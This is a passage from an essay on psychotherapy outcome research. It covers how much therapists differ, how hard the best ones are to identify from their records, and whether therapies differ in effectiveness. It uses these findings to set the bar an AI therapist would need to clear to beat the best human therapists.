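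The 5% average includes cases where the choice of therapist hardly matters and cases where it matters a lot. The severity of clients' problems is one of the more consistent influences on the therapists' share. In Saxon and Barkham's study of British primary care, reviewed by Johns and colleagues, that share rose from 1% to 10% as clients' initial problems became more severe. University counselling centres, whose clients tend to have milder problems, averaged only 2.4%. In the NIMH trial, Kim and colleagues' estimate on the Hamilton scale was 12% for the severely depressed patients, compared with 7% for everyone who completed treatment. Similarly, Ricks had noticed that his two therapists behaved most differently with the most disturbed adolescents.

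This is roughly what one would expect, because many people with mild problems get better whoever treats them, and their questionnaire scores have little room to improve. A client who is suicidal, distrustful or stuck gives a good therapist more opportunity to do something a weaker one would not.

The therapists' share also seems to grow with the length of treatment. In a later study of an English service, Saxon and colleagues found that therapists accounted for 2% of the variance among clients who had two sessions and 40% among those who had 20 or more. A share of 40% would put the SD between therapists at 0.63 of the SD between clients, so having a therapist one SD above average would make nearly as much difference as having therapy at all. But clients weren't assigned to a number of sessions. Those who stayed for 20 probably had more complicated problems, and therapists influence who stays,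 so the figures don't mean that the choice of therapist becomes 20 times as important for the same client if she keeps going.

In Wampold and Brown's analysis of 167 clients of 15 therapists, differences between therapists accounted for about 6% of the variation in results among clients not on psychiatric drugs, and 35% among those who had started a drug along with therapy. This is odd, because a drug should work about equally well whoever provides the therapy. Perhaps the better therapists gave clients more confidence in their tablets. The 35% could also be a fluke, since the sample was small, and Wampold and Brown call the analysis exploratory.

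Therapists may differ more in their results when they have more freedom in how they work. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) used a Dutch trial in which some therapists followed a tightly structured form of cognitive behavioural therapy. Others had much more latitude and practised psychodynamic therapy, which explores the relationship patterns that may lie behind a depression. Therapists accounted for 2–6% of the variance in results in the structured treatment and 10–16% in the flexible one, although the difference was significant on only one of three measures. Structure may not fully explain the difference, because the cognitive behavioural therapists were all psychologists, while the psychodynamic group also included psychiatrists and trainee psychiatrists. A more mixed group could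 have had more varied results with any therapy.

Petter, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, estimated a much lower share, 1.1%, from a trial of two treatments for chronic depression at nine German clinics. Both treatments had manuals, and the therapists were trained and supervised. The patients were severely depressed, so the share should have been high, given the evidence about severity. But each therapist treated only about three of them, and the plausible range runs from zero to 8.1%, which includes the usual 5%.

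The evidence for a very small effect is stronger in guided internet therapy, where clients work through a fixed programme and a therapist sends written feedback. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) covered three trials of one such programme for depression. The therapists accounted for 0.2% to 0.7% of the variance in symptom change, and the upper ends of the plausible ranges were only 1.0% to 3.3%. For the same client, two randomly chosen therapists would typically have produced results 0.12 to 0.28 points apart on the PHQ-9. The difference would be about 1.3 points if therapists accounted for 5% of the variance and the SD were 6, though part of the gap between these figures arises because the internet clients' scores were less spread out.

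| Source | Treatment | Therapists | Clients | Therapists' share of variance | Lead of a therapist two SDs above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wampold and Brown | Routine American outpatient therapy | 581 | 6,146 | 5% | 0.45 SD |
| Kim and colleagues | Two therapies with manuals | 17 | 119 | 1–12% | 0.2–0.7 SD |
| Mehta and colleagues | Structured cognitive behavioural therapy | 24 | 132 | 2–6% | 0.3–0.5 SD |
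| Mehta and colleagues | Flexible psychodynamic therapy | 35 | 122 | 10–16% | 0.6–0.8 SD |
| Petter and colleagues | Two therapies with manuals | 79 | 255 | 1.1% | 0.2 SD |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Guided internet programme | 71 | 4,589 | 0.2–0.7% | 0.1–0.2 SD |

The last column shows approximately how far above the average therapist an AI would need to be to match a therapist at the 98th percentile. It is calculated as twice the square root of the therapists' share. A small advantage would put an AI ahead of nearly all therapists in guided internet therapy, but in long, flexible treatment of people with severe problems, it could be well above average and still do worse than many therapists.

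As Johns and colleagues point out, a low therapist effect means only that therapists' results vary less around the average, whether that average is high or low, so it doesn't show that a treatment is good. In Heinrich and colleagues' trials, the therapists worked from partly prewritten text and most had the same supervisor, which may have held back the best therapists as well as helped the weakest.

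### Age, degrees and experience

Wampold and Brown found that therapists' age, sex, type of degree and years in practice did not explain why some got better results than others, which suggests that researchers can't recruit a strong comparison group from CVs alone. The therapists they studied had an average of 21 years' experience and accounted for 5.1% of the variance in results. If those characteristics explained the differences, adjusting for them should have brought that figure close to zero, but it stayed between 4.9% and 6.0%. The clients' age, sex and diagnosis did not explain the differences either.

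*Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed the same therapists over time. Comparing older therapists with younger ones can mislead, because the two groups may have trained differently or attracted different clients. The study used OQ-45 scores from 6,591 clients of 170 therapists, with an average of nearly five years of data per therapist and almost 18 years for one. On average, the therapists' results got very slightly worse. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for characteristics of the clients, caseloads and therapists, and when they removed outliers. Some therapists improved, and the therapists as a group became better at keeping clients from leaving early.

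The decline may not hold for therapists in general. Heinrich and colleagues cite a study of 241 therapists in which results hardly changed as therapists saw more clients. In one of their own internet trials, results got slightly worse as therapists treated more clients, and in another they stayed flat. None of these studies shows the steady improvement one would expect in a surgeon or a chess player.

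Poor feedback is a likely reason. Wampold and Brown cite a study in which 48 therapists failed to recognise which of their clients were getting worse. Therapists in private practice also rarely learn how other people's clients are doing, so those with below-average results may not know it. Johns and colleagues review a smaller study, of 17 therapists, in which the best predictor of good results was the time therapists spent deliberately working on their skills. Other studies have linked results to therapists' resilience and mindfulness, or to their interpersonal skills, which researchers can test directly.

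Part of the effect may also not come from the therapists. Services rarely assign clients to therapists at random, so a therapist whose clients have steady jobs and supportive families may look gifted, and adjusting for the first questionnaire score will not remove that advantage. In Saxon and Barkham's study, the therapists' share fell from 7.8% to 6.6% when the researchers allowed for how many high-risk clients each therapist had. At a Swedish clinic where staff used questionnaire scores to decide who should treat whom, the share was 6–10%, and the researchers suspected that this practice partly explained the figure. Better data on clients might bring the 5% down further, but probably not to zero, since differences also appeared in a few trials that randomised clients to therapists.

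### A small share and a large caseload

For one client choosing between two therapists, the 5% of variance in outcomes that is due to therapists is small. A client of a therapist one SD above average has about a 56% chance of doing better than a client of an average therapist. The other 95% of the variance comes from the clients, events in their lives, and error in the questionnaires.

Measurement error makes the therapists' share of the variance look smaller than it is. The questionnaire that Wampold and Brown used has a retest reliability of 0.80, so about a fifth of the variance in clients' final scores is probably measurement error or passing fluctuation, for which no therapist could be responsible. Without that fifth, the therapists' share would be roughly 9%. Kim and colleagues compare the therapists' share with the effect of getting therapy rather than none, which accounts for only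 about 13% of the variance in outcomes.

Differences between therapists add up because each therapist sees so many people. Wampold and Brown ranked 73 therapists, each with at least 18 clients, by the results of their earlier clients, then looked at how their later clients did. Among the later clients of therapists in the top quarter, 35% improved reliably, compared with 22% for the bottom quarter. The average improvement was 0.47 SD for the top quarter and 0.20 SD for the bottom. Saxon and Barkham's figures, cited by Mehta and colleagues, show a larger gap, with recovery rates of 77% for above-average therapists and 46% for below-average ones.

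Suppose half of an average therapist's clients recover. With an ICC of 0.05, about 59% would recover with a therapist one standard deviation above average, which is about 90 more people over a career of 1,000 clients. An AI with the same advantage and a million clients would add about 90,000 recoveries.

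## Whether the best therapists can be identified

Some therapists get better results than others, but it is hard to tell which ones. Most therapists don't know how they compare. *Are You Any Good…as a Therapist?* (Brown, Simon and Minami, 2016) cites a survey of 129 therapists in which a quarter put themselves in the top 10% and nobody put themselves below average. Reputation may be no better a guide. *The Implications of Therapist Effects for Routine Practice, Policy, and Training* (Boswell, Kraus and colleagues, 2017) notes that people assume whoever developed a treatment is good at giving it, though the inventors of surgical devices are unlikely all to be outstanding surgeons. An AI developer who wanted to show that its system beats the best therapists would therefore have to pick those therapists by their past clients' outcomes, which depend partly on luck.

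### How much of a good record is luck

A therapist's average result depends on her true level and on luck in which clients she saw. Her true level is the average she would get with an unlimited number of similar clients. The reliability of therapists' averages is the share of the variance in them that comes from differences in true level.

If we set the total variance in client outcomes to 1, the variance between therapists equals the ICC. The remaining 1 − ICC lies between clients of the same therapist, and averaging over *n* clients divides it by *n*. The reliability is therefore ICC / (ICC + (1 − ICC)/*n*), which simplifies to

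reliability = *n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.05, the reliability of a therapist's average is about 0.34 for 10 clients, 0.61 for 30 and 0.84 for 100. Each therapist needs 19 clients before true differences between therapists affect their averages as much as luck does. The reliability is also the correlation we would expect between therapists' averages for one set of *n* clients and their averages for the next *n*.

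Suppose one therapist is average and another is one standard deviation above average. If each sees 30 clients, the average therapist will have the better record about 19% of the time. With ten clients each, that rises to about 30%.

Statisticians estimate a therapist's true level by multiplying her lead over the average by the reliability, a correction called shrinkage. If her 30 clients did 0.40 SD better than average and the reliability is 0.6, she is probably about 0.24 SD better than average. Brown, Simon and Minami applied a version of this correction to 162,168 cases from 2,820 therapists. In the raw averages, therapists with few clients seemed to differ from one another much more than those with many, but most of that extra spread disappeared after the correction.

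### The best of a hundred

If the true levels of 100 therapists follow a bell curve, the best of them will on average be about 2.5 therapist SDs above the mean. With an ICC of 0.05 again, the SD between therapists is about 0.22 of the SD between clients, so the best therapist should be about 0.56 client SDs above average.

Researchers can't observe the therapists' true levels, so they rank them by their results with 30 clients each. The top-ranked therapist's record will typically be about 0.72 SD above average. This is more than even the best therapist's true lead, because the top-ranked therapist has usually had good luck as well as skill. Multiplying 0.72 by the reliability of 0.61 gives the top-ranked therapist an expected true lead of 0.44 SD. An AI would have to exceed that lead to beat the best therapist anyone could identify from these records.

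| Clients per therapist | Reliability | Lead on record of whoever ranks first | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.95 SD | 0.33 SD |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.72 SD | 0.44 SD |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.61 SD | 0.51 SD |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.56 SD | 0.56 SD |

When therapists are ranked on fewer clients each, the top-ranked therapist's results look better, but she is probably less skilled. If an AI's clients did 0.50 SD better than the average therapist's, it would beat the therapist who ranked first on 30 clients but would probably fall short of the therapist who is actually best, so the first comparison could overrate it. Comparing the AI with the top-ranked therapist's old results would underrate it, because it would lose to a result she probably couldn't repeat.

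The 0.44 SD is only an expected value, and the true lead of any one therapist with that record could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.71 SD. The expected lead of the first-ranked therapist also rises with the number of candidates, and would be 0.57 SD among 1,000 therapists.

The size of the therapist effect matters more. *Reliability of Therapist Effects in Practice-Based Psychotherapy Research* (Schiefele, Lutz, Barkham and colleagues, 2017) combined data on 48,648 patients of 1,800 therapists. Therapists accounted for 2.7% to 10.2% of the variance across the eight datasets, which would put the bar between 0.28 and 0.70 SD.

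Real therapists may not follow a bell curve either. In Brown, Simon and Minami's data, about a quarter of therapists had a before-and-after *d* below 0.68, and about a quarter had 0.90 or more. The best therapist with over 100 cases had a *d* of 1.64. On a bell curve with that spread, fewer than one therapist in a million would do so well. Perhaps a few therapists really are far better than the rest, in which case the true best is much more than 0.56 SD above average. But the data came from many kinds of clinic and included children as well as adults, so that therapist may have had unusual clients.

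### Testing the records on new clients

Wampold and Brown checked therapists' records against their later clients' results. Brown, Lambert and colleagues (2005) did the same with more therapists in *Identifying Highly Effective Psychotherapists in a Managed Care Environment*. They used questionnaire scores from 10,812 patients of 281 therapists, supplied by an American company that manages mental health care for insurers and employers. For each patient, they predicted a final score from the starting score and other characteristics, and measured how much better the patient did than predicted. They labelled the 71 therapists with the best averages, about a quarter of the total, "highly effective".

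In the first four years, the therapists had an average of 26.5 cases each, and the top group led the others by 5.9 points. Over the next year and a half, with new patients, its lead fell to 2.8 points. In unadjusted scores, the top group's patients improved more than three times as much as the others' in the first period, but only 1.53 times as much in the second.

The formula predicts a reliability of about 0.58 for 26.5 cases, so the lead should have shrunk to 3.4 points. It actually shrank to 2.8 points, or 0.47 of its original size. Taken at face value, that would mean an ICC of 0.033 rather than 0.05, but chance could explain the gap. If the adjusted scores varied about as much as those in Wampold and Brown's study, the 2.8-point lead has a margin of error of a little over a point either way. Caseloads were also uneven. Half of the therapists had 22 cases or fewer, for which the formula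 predicts a reliability of at most 0.54. Some therapists may also have got better or worse. The formula is rough, but its prediction was close enough for setting a bar.

Kraus, Bentley and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting therapist effectiveness from their own practice-based evidence*, tested 59 therapists with equal caseloads. They rated each therapist on her first 30 clients, then looked at her next 30. Therapists rated "exceptional" on the first 30 were significantly more likely to stay above average with the next 30. The first ratings therefore reflected more than luck, but being above average is a much lower standard than being exceptional. With an ICC of 0.05, a therapist whose first 30 clients put her one standard deviation above the mean of therapists' averages would have about a 78% chance of being above average with her next 30.

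Researchers may be able to predict a therapist's later results better from the same 30 clients if they also look at how much those clients' results vary. *Are high-performing therapists both effective and consistent?* (Owen, Drinane and colleagues, 2019) covered 275 therapists and 27,778 clients. Later clients did best when their therapist's first 30 clients had done well on average and had similar results. One possible reason is that a few exceptional recoveries can raise a therapist's average without being a good guide to how the next client will do.

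Picking out individual therapists is harder than picking out a group. *Therapist effects over time* (Johns, 2017) divided 40 months of data from an English public therapy service into five periods. It rated a therapist above or below average in a period only if the 95% range around their estimated level excluded the average. Of the 386 ratings, 353 (91%) were "average". Eighteen were "above average", and 11 of those went to therapists who got that rating only once. One therapist got it three times.

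Nine in ten of these therapists were not necessarily equally good. Each had about 31 patients per period, which, with an ICC of 0.05, is enough to separate only about one therapist in eight from the average. Even a therapist better than 98% of her colleagues would have been rated "above average" only about half the time. Such ratings would miss many of the best therapists, and a therapist who lost the label had not necessarily got worse.

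### Best at what?

A therapist may also be excellent with one kind of problem and poor with another. Kraus and colleagues used a questionnaire that covers 12 areas, including depression, sleep, substance misuse and suicidality. *Who Works for Whom and Why?* (Constantino, Boswell and colleagues, 2017) reports that, among these areas, therapists accounted for about 18% of the variance in substance misuse and 19% in quality of life, but 4% in psychosis and under 2% in mania. By the reliability formula, 30 clients would give a reliability of 0.87 for substance misuse and only 0.32 for mania. Records of that size could therefore work quite well for finding the best therapist for addiction but would be nearly useless for mania.

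An earlier study, *Therapist effectiveness* (Kraus, Castonguay and colleagues, 2011), covered 696 therapists with ten patients each. No therapist was reliably effective in all areas, and 4% were effective in none. With so few patients per therapist, many apparent strengths and weaknesses could have been luck. The 2016 study is better evidence, because therapists who had done well with depression in their first 30 clients tended to do well with it in the next 30. This consistency was specific to the area, so a single overall ranking would omit some of the information in the records.

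Which therapists look best depends on the outcome measured, even within one kind of treatment. *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* (Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues, 2024) compared 68 therapists at a Dutch clinic on symptom change, dropout, referrals elsewhere, length of treatment and client satisfaction. The correlations between these measures were weak, at most 0.32 in absolute value. Two groups of therapists did about equally well on symptoms, but about 7% of clients dropped out in one group (15 therapists) and 22% in the other (26 therapists). Clients who drop out often leave no final score, so a ranking on symptoms alone might rate a therapist who loses a fifth of her clients as equal to one who keeps nearly all of them.

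An AI could likewise outperform the therapists whose patients have the best depression scores, yet do worse than other therapists at keeping people in treatment or helping them stop drinking. Its developer would have to name an outcome and find the therapists with the best results on it before claiming that the AI outperforms the best therapists.

### Easy caseloads and missing forms

Testing therapists on new clients removes the effect of luck, but a therapist whose original clients had easier lives than her colleagues' clients will probably have the same advantage with her new clients.

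Researchers try to correct for this with case-mix adjustment, which compares each client's result with the result expected for someone with similar characteristics. In Brown, Lambert and colleagues' data, the starting score alone explained about 49% of the variance in final scores, and diagnosis, age and sex together added only 2%. Characteristics other than the starting score could still matter more than that, because the researchers had a diagnosis for only a third of the patients and did not adjust for money, housing or family support. Kraus and colleagues adjusted for more, including risk factors such as unemployment and divorce.

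Adjustment can also hide a therapist's good work. If a client first fills in the questionnaire at the third session, any improvement in the first two sessions is already included in her starting score, which makes her therapist look less effective. Brown, Lambert and colleagues allowed for this by adjusting for the session at which each client first completed the questionnaire.

Random assignment would control for differences between caseloads much better. Janse and colleagues' clinic came fairly close, because staff assigned clients to whichever therapist was available. Therapists there accounted for only 2.1% of the variance in symptom change after adjustment. We would expect such a small share if uneven caseloads normally exaggerate the differences between therapists, but everyone at the clinic also used the same brief therapy, which may have made their results more alike.

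Missing questionnaires may be a worse problem. At the Dutch clinic, therapists had no change score for an average of 38% of their clients, with a range of 15% to 61%. Suppose an average therapist never gets a final form from the 10% of her clients with the worst outcomes. Her remaining clients will look about 0.2 SD better than average, so she will appear nearly one SD above the average therapist. Collecting more forms in the same way won't correct this. It can happen without any dishonesty, since the clients who stop coming are often those she hasn't helped.

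In the American study, the therapists themselves sent in the forms, and Brown, Lambert and colleagues could not rule out that some did so selectively. Late in 2002, the company began approving further sessions automatically when a therapist submitted a form, and the number of forms rose sharply just as the test on new patients began. The company also funded the study and employed one of the researchers. Part of the 2.8-point lead could reflect which therapists returned which forms, though none of this suggests that the lead is spurious.

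Researchers can also rank only the therapists they have data on. The 281 in that study were fewer than 5% of the 5,834 individual therapists in the database, because the rest had not submitted enough cases. Boswell and colleagues suggest that experienced therapists whose clients pay out of pocket may be especially unlikely to track outcomes. If some of the best therapists don't track outcomes, they won't appear in any ranking.

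### Good enough for referral?

Boswell and colleagues argue that services should use therapists' records to decide where to send clients. They cite a simulation in which replacing the worst 5% of therapists led to thousands more clients responding to treatment over ten years. Critics could reply that a service can't reliably tell who those 5% are, and Johns's results partly support this objection.

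A referral service can improve outcomes even if it misjudges many individual therapists. With 30 past clients per therapist and an ICC of 0.05, clients sent to the apparent top quarter would do about 0.22 SD better than with an average therapist. Sending them to the true top quarter would raise the gain to 0.28 SD, so the service would achieve about 78% of the possible benefit. A client wrongly sent to an average therapist would be no worse off than with one picked at random.

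*Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual* (Constantino, Boswell and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence, from a randomised trial at six clinics in Cleveland. The researchers used records of at least 15 past clients per therapist to rate each therapist's strengths and weaknesses in the 12 areas. They then randomised patients either to a therapist whose record suited their main problems or to the clinics' usual assignment. The analysis covered 218 patients and 48 therapists. Matched patients improved faster, with a *d* of 0.75 for symptoms and functioning and 0.50 for general distress. The difference in how fast distress improved was 0.16 points a week, which adds up to about 2.6 points over a full 16 weeks, or roughly 0.3 of the patients' SD at the start.

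Matching seems to have worked largely by avoiding bad fits. *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports that 59% of matched patients saw a therapist with no measured weaknesses but also no measured strength in the patient's three worst areas. Only 9% got the best kind of match, a therapist with strengths in all three and no weaknesses elsewhere. Among patients the clinics assigned as usual, about 36% had a therapist who met none of the matching criteria. Over a third of the therapists had no measured strengths. Most therapists treated patients from both groups, so the trial is evidence that a therapist does better with suitable patients, but it doesn't show which therapists are best.

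Publishing a ranking is harder to justify. A therapist could lose clients because of one unlucky year, and she might protect her rank by turning away people unlikely to improve. Boswell and colleagues advise against publishing individual results and prefer to call a therapist "better matched" rather than "better".

Comparing an AI with the best therapists is more like referring clients than ranking therapists, provided that researchers choose a group of therapists and count only new clients. If they recruited the ten with the best records out of 100 therapists, each with 30 past clients, the group would be expected to perform about 0.30 SD above average. The true top ten would be about 0.39 SD above average, and the single best therapist about 0.56 SD. An AI that was 0.35 SD above average could therefore beat the recruited group and still be worse than several of the original 100 therapists.

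## Whether some therapies work better than others

A client's results depend partly on who her therapist is, and may also depend on which therapy she gets. After ninety years of debate and hundreds of trials, researchers still disagree about whether the main therapies differ in how well they work. Anyone who compares an AI with human therapists will use the same kind of trial, so it matters whether these trials can detect a real difference.

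### The Dodo bird verdict

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noted that proponents of every form of therapy, including psychoanalysis, persuasion and Christian Science, could cite cures. Because their theories contradicted one another, he doubted that a cure was good evidence for the theory behind it. He suggested that the therapies might work through something they shared, which their founders had overlooked. He opened his paper with the Dodo's verdict on a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that everybody has won and all must have prizes.

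Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky reviewed the published trials in 1975 and found that therapies generally did about equally well, a result known as the Dodo bird verdict. Two years later, Smith and Glass reached a similar conclusion with a meta-analysis. But Smith and Glass mostly compared each therapy with a control group, not with other therapies. If researchers had tested behavioural therapies on easier problems or with more sensitive questionnaires, those therapies would have looked better even if they were no more effective.

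For a stricter test, Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, searched six journals from 1970 to 1995 for trials that directly compared two or more bona fide treatments. A treatment counted as bona fide if a therapist with at least a master's degree adapted it to the client and it dealt with a problem that people might reasonably take to a therapist. It also had to meet two of four further conditions, such as having a manual or drawing on an established approach. These conditions excluded treatments that researchers had devised only as controls. They found 277 comparisons.

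Averaging the results was awkward because their signs were arbitrary. If cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) beats psychodynamic therapy by 0.3, the result is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on which therapy's score is subtracted from the other's. Wampold and colleagues tried two solutions.

First they gave each difference between therapies a plus or minus sign at random. This put the average near zero, so they looked at the spread. If therapies really differ, there should be more large differences in both directions than chance would produce. The statistic Q measures the spread by squaring each difference, dividing it by the variance expected from chance, and adding up the values. If there are no real differences, Q should be about equal to the number of comparisons. It was 241 for the 277 comparisons. In the strictest version of the data, which used only the last measurement from each trial and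 allowed for trials with three treatments, Q was 137 for 136 comparisons.

The published margins of error allow a rough estimate of the differences this test could have detected. If pairs of treatments had typically differed by 0.2 SD in either direction, Q in the strictest version should have been about 205, which would have been clearly significant. If they had typically differed by 0.1 SD, Q should have been about 153, which would not have been.

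The second solution was to count every difference as positive. The average came to between 0.18 and 0.21, depending on the version of the data. This is an overestimate, because even two identical treatments will get slightly different results in any trial. By a rough calculation from the same margins of error, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.2. Wampold and colleagues therefore treat 0.2 as an upper bound. The share of outcome variance that corresponds to a given *d* is

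*d*² / (*d*² + 4),

which is about 1% for a *d* of 0.2. The therapist effect, at about 5%, is several times larger.

Differences in how well therapies worked were no larger in later trials than in earlier ones. This counts against the suggestion that poor research methods had hidden the differences, because they should then have grown as methods improved. The differences were also no larger between very different therapies than between similar ones.

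The upper bound applies only to the average difference, and a few pairs of therapies could differ by much more. Wampold and colleagues warn against concluding that all therapies work equally well for all disorders, because behavioural treatments were overrepresented in the trials and many combinations of therapy and disorder were missing. Sanders (2026) points out in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* that some of the trials dealt with problems such as underachievement at high school. Few therapies were designed for that, and including such trials could dilute differences that matter for depression or panic.

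### The evidence for differences

*Is cognitive-behavioral therapy more effective than other therapies?* (Tolin, 2010) avoided the problem of direction by always comparing CBT with another therapy. Across 26 trials with 1,981 participants, CBT did better on the main symptoms by 0.22 at the end of treatment, 0.47 six months later and 0.34 after a year. Its lead over psychodynamic therapy was 0.28. If the lead really grows after treatment ends, trials that stop at the last session will miss much of it.

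The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British group that assessed the quality of reviews, called Tolin's conclusions tentative. Unpublished trials with null results could have overturned some of them, and he had made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. The lead of 0.43 he found for anxiety disorders came from only five comparisons. According to Sanders, Baardseth and colleagues later analysed 13 trials for anxiety disorders and found a lead of 0.14, which was no longer significant. Tolin reanalysed their data and got the same figure.

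In 2014 Marcus and colleagues repeated Wampold's test, but separated the symptoms each treatment targeted from other outcomes. Sanders reports that therapies differed significantly on the target symptoms, with a Q of 107 where chance would give about 49. CBT was ahead by 0.16 on these symptoms, both at the end of treatment and later. The therapies did not differ significantly on other measures, such as quality of life. Wampold thinks these broader measures are closer to what matters. Sanders disagrees, and people who seek help for panic attacks presumably want fewer of them.

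Sanders's own meta-analysis also found significant differences between individual treatments, averaging 0.27 when every difference is counted as positive. CBT outperformed other families of therapy by 0.15, while treatments within the same family differed by 0.24. The 0.24 presumably also comes from counting every difference as positive, since there is no natural order in which to compare two versions of CBT, and chance will have inflated it. The two figures therefore don't show that the choice of family matters less than the choice within it. Most of the trials also had a high risk of bias.

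The evidence that therapies differ in effectiveness is stronger for some disorders than for others. The table shows results from earlier meta-analyses, collected in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019). EMDR (eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing) is a trauma treatment in which clients recall the event while moving their eyes from side to side.

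| Problem | Comparison | Lead of the first treatment (*d*) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT and other therapies | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Depression | CBT and supportive therapy | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Psychotic disorders | CBT and other therapies | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Eating disorders | CBT and other therapies | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Post-traumatic stress | EMDR and CBT | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.86 |
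| Post-traumatic stress | Trauma-focused CBT and other therapies | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Social anxiety | CBT and psychodynamic therapy | 0.56 | 0.11 to 1.03 |

Defenders of the Dodo bird verdict reply that "other therapies" often include weak ones that nobody would offer as a serious treatment. In at least one case, CBT had seemed better than other treatments for depression, but its lead disappeared when researchers counted only bona fide alternatives. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that weak alternatives can't explain EMDR's lead over CBT, because both are bona fide. But the estimate of that lead has a wide range, and results varied a lot between trials.

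The social anxiety figure comes from a network meta-analysis, which also uses indirect evidence. If therapies A and B have each been tested against a waiting list, researchers can estimate how A compares with B even if no trial has compared them. This adds a lot of data, but it works only if the waiting lists, clients and settings were similar enough. *Psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, 2021), a network meta-analysis of eight therapies, found few significant differences between them. It covered 331 trials with 34,285 patients, according to Healio's *Certain psychotherapies offer effective long-term treatment for adult depression* (2021).

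Exposure, in which clients face what they fear until it frightens them less, is probably the best-known example of a treatment for specific disorders. Many clinicians think it works far better than any other treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the interview *Bruce Wampold on What Actually Makes Us Good Therapists*, Wampold agrees that it works fairly well but says that nobody has compared it with another bona fide treatment. That seems too strong, because his own 1997 meta-analysis included a trial comparing exposure with cognitive therapy for the disorder. For panic disorder, Sanders describes a meta-analysis of five trials in which CBT beat relaxation by 0.34 on panic symptoms. The same researchers found no significant difference between the two for generalised anxiety.

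The main therapies for depression seem to work almost equally well. For some other disorders, including post-traumatic stress, some therapies probably work better than others, though how much better is uncertain.

### What therapies have in common

Rosenzweig's guess about shared ingredients has become the theory of common factors. Cuijpers and colleagues describe its main versions. In the 1960s Jerome Frank proposed four such factors: a working relationship, a believable rationale, a structured set of procedures or rituals, and a setting associated with healing. In Wampold's later contextual model, client and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. The client has a relationship with someone who cares, gains hope from an explanation of her problems and a plan for coping with them, and does something healthy by carrying out the tasks of the therapy.

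So therapists still need a method under this model. A client who practises challenging gloomy thoughts and one who works on her marriage may both get better, because each believes in her plan and is doing something useful. A therapist who only chatted warmly would leave out much of the treatment.

Clinicians often quote a pie chart from 1992 that attributes 30% of improvement to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, 15% to expectations and 40% to events outside therapy. Cuijpers and colleagues explain that these figures were rough impressions from the literature. One later meta-analysis tried to estimate the shares for depression, and attributed about 17% of improvement to specific techniques and about half to common factors. But the estimate depended heavily on which therapy the researchers favoured.

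The therapeutic alliance is the most studied common factor. Clients who rate it higher tend to have better outcomes, with a correlation usually put at just under 0.3, which means the two share about 8% of their variance. Nobody disputes the correlation, but it has several possible explanations. A good alliance may help clients improve. Feeling better by the third session may make clients like their therapist more. Or people with stable lives and trusting friendships may both get on well with therapists and recover more easily.

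In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) analyzed 152 studies to see whether therapists contribute to the correlation between alliance and outcome. The strength of the correlation varied with the number of clients per therapist, even after they controlled for who rated the alliance and which questionnaire they used. They conclude that therapists do contribute, so the correlation probably doesn't come only from some clients being easier to get on with. This doesn't establish that alliance causes improvement, because a therapist whose clients improve quickly for some other reason might also get higher alliance ratings.

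Cuijpers and colleagues argue that to show this, researchers would need to find that alliance improves before symptoms do, that a stronger alliance brings more improvement, and that no third factor explains both. They would also need experiments and a strong theory. No common factor or specific technique has yet met this standard.

Equal results are also weak evidence for common factors, because two therapies with no active ingredient in common could still work equally well. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others. If a therapy improves one of these, the others may improve too.

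### Why small trials end in ties

Most trials that compare two therapies are too small to find the differences that researchers are arguing about. With *n* people in each group, the typical chance error in *d* is about √(2/*n*), which is 0.2 for 50 people per group. To be statistically significant, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 times as large as that error, or about 0.39. If the true difference is 0.2, a trial of this size has only about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference in that direction, and this probability is called the trial's power.

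The table gives the statistical power for several trial sizes. A *d* of 0.2 is Wampold's upper bound for the average difference between therapies, 0.44 is the expected lead of the top-ranked therapist when 100 therapists are ranked on 30 clients each, and 0.8 is roughly the effect of therapy compared with no treatment.

| People per group | Power if *d* = 0.2 | Power if *d* = 0.44 | Power if *d* = 0.8 |
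|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11% | 35% | 82% |
| 50 | 17% | 59% | 98% |
| 100 | 29% | 88% | over 99% |
| 393 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

Trials of ordinary size can therefore show that therapy is better than nothing, but they are usually too small to show which therapy is best. Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that depressed patients would notice a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, which takes 548 patients to detect reliably. The average trial in their meta-analysis of CBT against other therapies for depression had 52 patients. The few small trials that do find a significant difference will usually exaggerate it. With 50 people per group and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result is at least about twice the true difference.

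Pooling the trials gives a more precise estimate. The first row of the earlier table combines 41 comparisons for depression, and its range excludes differences of 0.11 or more in either direction. The small size of each trial therefore can't explain why no larger difference appeared. But pooling doesn't average out bias as it does chance, and Cuijpers and colleagues rated only 22% of 289 trials of therapy for depression as having a low risk of bias. If researchers kept only those trials, even a meta-analysis would lack the power to find small differences.

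An average can also combine trials that had different results. Researchers check for this with *I*², the percentage of the variation between trials that chance can't explain. In trials comparing CBT with supportive therapy for depression, *I*² was 27%, which is low, but the plausible range was 0% to 59%, so we don't know whether those trials agreed.

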